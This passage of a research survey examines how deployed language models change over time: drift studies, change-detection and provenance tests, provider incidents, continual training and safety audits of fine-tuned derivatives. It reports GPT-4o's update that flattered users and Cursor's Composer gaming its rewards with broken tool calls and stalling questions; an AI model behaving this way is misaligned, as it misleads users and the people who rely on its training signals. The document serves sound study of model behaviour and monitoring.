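The prime-number result attracted the most attention. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called a complete reversal. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered that a number was prime would have had a perfect score.

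Narayanan and Kapoor ran the prime-number test again on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called a number prime and the June version nearly always called it composite, whatever the number was. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only their default guesses had changed.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the revised version of their paper. Their breakdown of the answers gives these figures for GPT-4:

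| Version | Primes labelled correctly | Composites labelled correctly | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The overall score depends on the mixture of numbers in the test. If a share q of them are prime, then

accuracy = q · a + (1 − q) · b

where a is the accuracy on primes and b the accuracy on composites. With all primes, GPT-4 seems to collapse, and with half primes it seems to get much worse. But only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range in the test, are prime. On numbers drawn at random from that range, the March version would score about 73% and the June version about 89%, and the same change in the model would look like a large improvement.

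The two teams also got different results on composites. The March version labelled 70% of them correctly in one test and hardly any in the other, probably because the teams chose different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and about two thirds of the composites in the range are even or end in 5. A model that labelled those as composite from the last digit and everything else as prime would get about 67% of the composites right.

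The prime-number test is poor evidence that GPT-4 lost mathematical ability. Guessing explains the happy-number results less easily, because working step by step raised the March version's score from 27.0% to 83.6%. Users who relied on that improvement lost something useful. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) described the change as one of behaviour, with slightly different prompts needed to bring out the same capability, but they had not tested the happy-number task.

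Their argument also assumes that models acquire capabilities in pre-training and that fine-tuning mostly changes behaviour. But reinforcement learning can add skills too, so this division is less reliable than it seemed. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what the company had done to the models between March and June, so the study can't confirm that fine-tuning caused the drift, although it is a plausible cause.

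### A test for whether a service has changed

Comparing versions on thousands of questions is expensive, and it works best when someone already knows there are two versions. A cheaper approach is to test for any change at all and investigate only if one is detected. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, which needs only the first token of each answer.

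The test uses the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most probable token. But for some prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny rounding differences between requests determine which one it picks. Even a slight change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. To find such prompts, the researchers send very short random ones three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer.

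They collect n₁ answers to a tied prompt at the start and n₂ answers later. In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if any token turns up in one sample but not in the other. Suppose that k tokens are tied and equally likely. If nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

If the service has changed, the probability of missing it is at most

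(s/k₁)^n₁ · (s/k₂)^n₂

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of tied tokens before and after the change, and s is the number that appear in both sets.

With two tied tokens, 50 answers at the start and 3 later, the probability of a false alarm is at most 25%. Nearly all of this comes from the chance that the three later answers are all the same, which is as likely as three coin tosses all matching. If a change leaves only one of the two tokens, the probability of missing it is below one in a quadrillion, because all 50 early answers would have to have been that token. Ten later answers instead of three would lower the limit on false alarms to 0.2%.

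Chauvin and colleagues still use three later answers per prompt, but with five prompts, which can reduce false alarms. Suppose the test raised an alarm only when every prompt gave three identical answers. If the ties were even, an unchanged model would trigger it with a probability of (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. But if a change broke four ties and left the fifth intact, the test would miss it three times out of four. The researchers therefore average the differences over the prompts and set a threshold on the average. If one token came up 90% of the time instead, an unchanged model would give three identical answers to a prompt with a probability of 73%.

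The full method was tested on nine open models with up to 9 billion weights. The models were altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. The AUC for telling changed models from unchanged ones was 0.9 (chance would give 0.5), and 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly testing at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $2.20 a year.

A test this sensitive can detect a single training step, which would hardly alter any answer in a way users might notice, so an alarm doesn't show whether the change matters. *You've Changed* (2025) compares whole collections of generated text using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples come from the same distribution. This method can also detect subtle instructions that someone has slipped into the prompt, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the weights have changed.

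### Changes found by monitoring

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, which gives a tester far more information. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each an address at which one provider serves one model. The probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only differences far outside an endpoint's usual range.

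They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where about six would be expected at the average rate. This suggests OpenAI does keep the versions it offers to programmers stable, but it is weak evidence about the ChatGPT app, which OpenAI updates separately.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with open weights. A company that sells access to such a model has little reason to fine-tune it without saying so, because its customers chose the published version. New software, compressed weights or a different model under the old name seem more likely causes. The researchers asked several providers about the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

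Chauvin and colleagues used the later test, on tied prompts, to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Only one of these changes has a firm explanation. According to its public change log, the provider Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. It would therefore be wrong to count all eight changes as drift from fine-tuning. Two more may have been similar replacements of one DeepSeek model by another.

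### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has explained in unusual detail the training behind one change, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone, so the problem may have come from an interaction between them, which separate tests can't detect.

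A small change in the balance between reward signals can reverse what training rewards. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.62, and reinforcement learning starts to make flattery more likely.

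The results of OpenAI's automatic tests before launch generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured flattery. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to earn good ratings was likely to do well in them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

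Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt, which it says was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. An outsider testing GPT-4o every day would have recorded three shifts in behaviour within a week, the first caused by training, the second by the prompt and the third by the return of the old weights.

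This is the clearest public case of post-training changing the behaviour of a large commercial service, but it may not be an example of post-release fine-tuning. OpenAI describes each such update as new post-training, which starts from a pre-trained base model. The April version may therefore have been a second model made from the same base, rather than the released model trained further. In either case, most of the pre-training was probably the same, so the episode shows how much a developer can change a model's manner without repeating pre-training.

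The announcement gave users little warning. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the entry for 25 April mentions "subtle changes to the way it responds".

### Serving faults and prompt changes

A few months later, users of Anthropic's Claude complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, attributes the problem to faults in the systems that run the models rather than to training. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. Later that month, a wrong setting made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. A fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs for the processors, sometimes removed the most probable token from the choices.

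The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers sharply increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so a few people had a bad experience while most noticed nothing. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault began.

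Ordinary tests can easily miss a fault this rare. If a model normally gets 80% on a 1,000-question test, its score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests, and makes every one of those answers wrong, lowers the score by only 0.6 points. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which makes the fault even harder to notice. An update to the weights, by contrast, reaches everyone who uses the new version, which may be one reason OpenAI recognised its mistake within days.

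A few words in a system prompt can also lower quality. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problems to three product changes that left the model weights unaffected. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that, LeadDev reports, kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning and made the model seem forgetful.

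The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Anthropic had seen no problem in its internal tests. devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks* reports that after the complaints, Anthropic ran further tests to isolate the instruction's effect and found a 3% drop in quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. It says neither its staff's use of the tool nor its tests at first reproduced the problems users reported.

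Prompt changes can also change how a model behaves in public. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Telling training from other causes

Outsiders can sometimes narrow down the cause of a decline by comparing different routes to the same model. In August 2025, misrouted requests peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own service but at only 0.18% on Amazon's, and they stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. If new weights had caused the decline, it should have appeared wherever those weights were used. The 2026 faults affected Claude Code but not the API. Running the same tasks through both, with the same instructions and reasoning effort, would have suggested that the cause was in the product rather than the model. If a model's weights are public,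 a tester can also run them on a separate machine and compare the answers with the provider's.

These comparisons can rule out training more reliably than they can confirm it. If behaviour changes on every route on the same day, the developer may have introduced new weights or changed a default setting everywhere. Even when the weights are certain to be new, the model's answers don't show whether the developer continued the old training, repeated the post-training with different data or switched to another base model.

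Outsiders also can't calculate how much of the drift comes from fine-tuning. They would need to test both the old and new weights with both the old and new prompts, and usually only the developer has all four combinations. Anthropic's tests on the length limit made this kind of comparison, using the same weights with and without the instruction. Publishing such tests after every update would do more to explain drift than outside monitoring can.

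### Updates under an unchanged name

OpenAI repeatedly changed models already in use during 2026. Its release notes record an update to GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February for a more measured tone, one to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March that reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe", and one to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May for answers that were easier to read. None of these updates changed the model's name. Programmers could use the February version as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). Such a name can point to a new version from one day to the next, unlike a name that contains a date.

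OpenAI seldom explains in the notes how it made a change. In October 2025, it did say that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of emotional distress more accurately. In the entry for 22 January 2026, which is headed as a system prompt update, it described GPT-5.2 Instant as more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. In the February entry for the same model, it also promised a tone that suits the context but didn't mention a method, so this change could have had a different cause from the similar one in January.

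OpenAI also changed settings. On 10 January 2026, it reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on an answer at two of its levels, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It accidentally reduced the time at the "Extended" level as well, and did not restore it until 4 February. Anyone who tested the model at that level during that period might have concluded that it had become less capable, although the notes describe only a change of setting.

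Small updates can also have unwanted side effects. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after introducing it. OpenAI had intended the update to improve the length of the model's answers, but automatic monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. The case resembles the experiments in which harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals, but OpenAI did not say whether the model had become less safe or why the flags had increased.

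One model name can even cover two versions on the same day. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's notices, the update applied to signed-out users and those on the Free and Go plans, while the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. The Decoder describes a similar split for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI updated in ChatGPT but not in its Work and Codex products. Researchers who compare commercial models therefore have to record the subscription and product as well as the name and date.

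Some updates change the system around the model. In autumn 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 Pro faster and let several agents work on parts of a task at the same time. OpenAI's notice about the update doesn't mention training.

### Training on user interactions

Cursor, which makes a programming tool of the same name, has gone furthest towards continual training. In March 2026, it described a method called real-time reinforcement learning for its coding model, Composer, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. The company collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and trains the model on them. Cursor says that this can produce a new version every five hours. In this case, training after release clearly changes the model, using data from the released model's own work.

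Part of the appeal of using real sessions is that developers don't have to simulate users, who are much harder to simulate than a computer. According to a summary by daily.dev, the method led users to keep Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more often and send 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before answers fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, at least on the measures the company chose.

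The model also learned unintended ways to earn rewards. It sometimes produced broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, and it asked unnecessary questions to put off making edits that users might dislike. GPT-4o's flattery had a similar origin, since it too came from a training signal based on users' reactions that favoured behaviour that did not serve them. Frequent updates let a developer correct such behaviour quickly, but they also create more opportunities for new problems to develop.

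Frequent updates also make testing harder. At one version every five hours, a model could go through more than 30 versions in a week. By the time a day-long safety test finished, most users would already be using newer weights, and an alarm sensitive to a single training step would go off several times a day. Testers would need to repeat a short set of behavioural tests often and compare the results with a version from weeks earlier, because many small changes could add up to a large one even if no single update stood out.

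## Surveys of fine-tuned models published by others

Outsiders can often compare the weights of an open model before and after fine-tuning, which they can rarely do with a commercial model. Many people who fine-tune open models publish the result, and the original stays available. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosts a great many such pairs.

### The recorded family trees

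Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected Hugging Face's records for 1.86 million models and found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. The site also holds compressed copies, LoRA and similar adapters, and merges of several models. Compressed copies can outnumber fine-tuned models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations, and of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tunes and 13 were compressed copies.

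A large share of the fine-tunes come from a few parent models. The sibling counts imply that the average fine-tune shares its parent with about 1,250 others. About 41,000 of the fine-tunes, or 21%, have a parent that is itself a fine-tune. These figures mix training before release with training after it, because the parent links don't record who did the training. For example, a developer's chat model can appear as the child of the same developer's base model.

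Laufer and colleagues also compared the information recorded for parent and child models. The licence differs in 15% of pairs. When it does, it usually changes from a restrictive company licence to a permissive one, even where that may break the parent's terms. The task label, such as text generation or classification, differs in 23%. Child models tend to have fewer languages listed, often only English, and their documentation is about half as long.

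Two models derived from the same parent have more similar records than a parent and its derivative do, which random changes wouldn't produce. Shared software may explain part of this, since about 30% of derivatives have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". These comparisons are of the models' labels, not their behaviour. A derivative that lists only English may still answer in French, and changing its licence doesn't affect its answers.

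### Recognising a parent from its answers

The family trees also rely on publishers to name the model they fine-tuned, which a company won't do if it wants to pass the result off as its own work. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test of whether one model was derived from another that needs only the suspect model's answers.

The tester sends the same unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", to the suspect model, its possible parents and a set of control models. For each sentence, the tester records only the first token each model writes. The similarity between the suspect and another model is the share of sentences on which their first tokens match.

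A high share means little by itself, because language is predictable. Across the smaller pre-trained models in the study, two models matched on about 33% of sentences on average, and two sizes of GPT-2 matched on 64%. The test therefore asks whether the most similar candidate matches the suspect significantly more often than every other model does. If μ is the candidate's share, μᵢ a rival's, μ̄ the average of the two and T the number of sentences, the usual statistic for comparing two proportions is

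z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2μ̄(1 − μ̄)/T)

Suppose the candidate matches on 46% of sentences and its closest rival on 42%. With 500 sentences, z is 1.27, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time. With 1,000 sentences, z is 1.80 and the probability is 3.6%, below the usual limit of 5%. The method applies stricter limits to the more distant rivals to keep the overall risk of a statistical false alarm at 5%.

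Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on 100 derivatives of ten models with roughly 1 to 4 billion weights, and on a larger collection of models with under 1 billion weights, which included 383 derivatives. Precision is the share of the test's results that were correct, and recall is the share of derivatives whose parent the test identified.

| Sentences | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
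|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more sentences identifies more parent models, but it also makes the test sensitive to weak similarities that have other causes, such as similar training data. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones.

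*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) builds a family tree of models from their outputs. It had models continue 128 short pieces of text 32 times each, compared the first four characters of the continuations, and converted the similarities into distances between models. The method mostly grouped 111 open and 45 closed models into their known families. But it also placed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models close together, although none derives from another. These models were all trained on versions of the same web collection, so models can resemble each other because they share training data as well as because they share weights.

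Both methods are easier to use on models that nobody has disguised. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the suspect model's maker isn't trying to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that also needs only text from the suspect model, makes the same assumption.

### What a recognisable parent does and doesn't show

With 3,000 sentences, fine-tuned models were more similar to their true parent than to any other pre-trained model in 93% of cases for the larger models and 89% for the smaller ones. So ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves a model closest to its parent, at least in how it continues a neutral sentence, which means much of what the parent learned must survive.

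The figures may slightly undercount failures. For some of the smaller models, the researchers had no record of the parent and inferred it partly from similar weights. This method could have missed derivatives that had changed too much to be recognised.

The test also can't show which period of the parent's training survived. Some of the ten larger parents were base models and others were released chat models, but the list didn't include both versions of any model. A derivative of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct could have lost everything Meta's post-training added and still have resembled that model more than any of the other nine. Adding the Llama base model to the list would show whether the derivative was closer to the base model or the Instruct model.

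The match rate also doesn't measure what users care about. A derivative could stop refusing dangerous requests and still finish sentences about scholars exactly as its parent does. Another could give the same advice as its parent but open every answer with a new stock phrase, and the test would find no resemblance. Yax and colleagues' distances come closer, since they predicted about half the variation in benchmark scores among model families left out of the fitting, but those benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning.

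### Audits of safety

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared eleven public derivatives of two small released models, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Qwen3 1.7B, with their parents. They used 15 benchmarks, and three language models judged the answers by majority vote. The table shows some of the derivatives and the averages for all eleven. The figures are changes from the parent in percentage points, and a minus sign always means worse.

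| Derivative | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Llama: Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Llama: Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Llama: CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Qwen: Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
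| Qwen: hh_harmful | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Qwen: Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| Average of seven Llama derivatives | −3.1 | −0.6 | +2.4 | −9.0 |
| Average of four Qwen derivatives | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |

All eleven derivatives lost general ability. Eight became less safe on harmful requests and three became safer, but most of the changes were only a few points. Han and Takahashi report larger average losses for the Llama family, 4.9 points on harmful requests and 4.8 on cyber misuse, because they count the Llama base model as a fine-tuned model. The table excludes it, which removes nearly all of the average loss on cyber misuse.

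Aegis-SFT-DPO scored within five points of that base model on every measure. Elasticity would predict such a return towards pre-training behaviour, but the scores would look much the same if its publisher had started from the base model.

A derivative's stated purpose was a poor guide to how it behaved. The "abliterated" derivative, which had been edited to remove refusals, hardly differed from its parent. The derivative trained on harmful data scored less than three points lower on harmful requests and rejected far more harmless ones. Internal measurements were also a poor guide. In Sushi-Coder, the direction in the activations associated with refusing had barely changed, although the model had become worse on all four measures.

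Qwen3-1.7B-FC, a derivative for calling software functions, improved most on harmful requests, but its acceptance rate for harmless requests also fell by 30 points. Part of its gain may therefore come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

Fine-tuning has similarly varied effects on larger models in specialist use. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, analysed 100 models, including widely used medical and legal derivatives and some that they fine-tuned under controlled conditions. Many models improved on some safety tests and got worse on others. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their parent models and found no significant overall benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its parent. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe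 than theirs, and the result for MedGemma depended on its size.

Audits that use different benchmarks can reach opposite conclusions about the same model, so such disagreements needn't mean that the fine-tuned models differ so much. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on school mathematics, looked much less harmful than the original on one benchmark and more harmful on another.

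### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a fine-tuned version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. eWeek reports that the original sometimes refused questions on politically sensitive subjects or gave answers that matched the Chinese government's position, and that Perplexity didn't want to use it in that form. According to the *R1 1776* entry in the AI tools directory There's AI For That, the company identified about 300 censored topics, gathered about 40,000 user prompts in several languages and trained the model on answers that included written reasoning.

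To check the result, Perplexity put together more than 1,000 test questions in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely a model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer, according to the model's documentation, Perplexity's *R1 1776*. TBPN Digest's *Perplexity open-sources r1-1776, an uncensored DeepSeek r1 variant* (2025) reports that the company compared the new model with the original R1 on this measure. Perplexity also tested mathematics and reasoning, and OpenRouter's *R1 1776* describes the scores as similar to the original's.

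Perplexity's model is a clear case of an outsider fine-tuning a model after release. It suggests that a company can retrain one habit of a large reasoning model with a modest amount of data and keep the skills it wants. Perplexity also calls the model unbiased and accurate, but a test of evasion can't establish either, because a model that answered every question about China directly but with the opposite slant would get a perfect score. Tests of evasion and skill also wouldn't show whether the model had become more willing to answer dangerous requests. This is worth checking because even ordinary instruction data can weaken refusals.

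Perplexity also chose both the training topics and the test questions. A stronger check would be for other people to ask both models their own questions about subjects outside the 300 topics, including subjects that are sensitive in other countries.

### Who publishes derivatives

R1 1776 is public because it was fine-tuned specifically to change the model's answers. Many derivatives on Hugging Face are public for the same reason, since their makers wanted a model that refuses less, plays a character or does better on a benchmark. A company that fine-tunes a model to sort its invoices has little reason to publish it.

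The average change across public fine-tuned models depends on the share fine-tuned for each purpose. In an invented example, deliberately removing refusals lowers a safety score by 60 points, while ordinary fine-tuning lowers it by 5. If a fifth of the public models had their refusals deliberately removed and the rest had ordinary fine-tuning, the average loss is 16 points. That average is correct for the public models as a group, but it is more than three times the loss a company fine-tuning for an ordinary task should expect.

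A random sample of derivatives from the site would only give a better estimate of the same mixture, and it would count an abandoned experiment as heavily as a model with a million users. Weighting by downloads would come closer to what people use, but it would still leave out private models.

Most audits don't sample at random. Han and Takahashi began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, favoured those with good documentation, and deliberately included some unsafe ones. Nikolić and colleagues chose popular models and, for their larger collection, discarded those of low quality. Good documentation may go with more careful training, which would make derivatives look safer than they usually are, while deliberately including unsafe models has the opposite effect. We can't tell from the published averages which bias is larger.

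Companies that run fine-tuning services are best placed to measure how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, because they hold both the original model and their customers' private versions. With customers' permission, they could run the same tests on the original and each fine-tuned version, then publish how widely the changes vary without revealing anyone's data. Until they do, a customer learns more by testing its own fine-tuned model against the original than from any public average.
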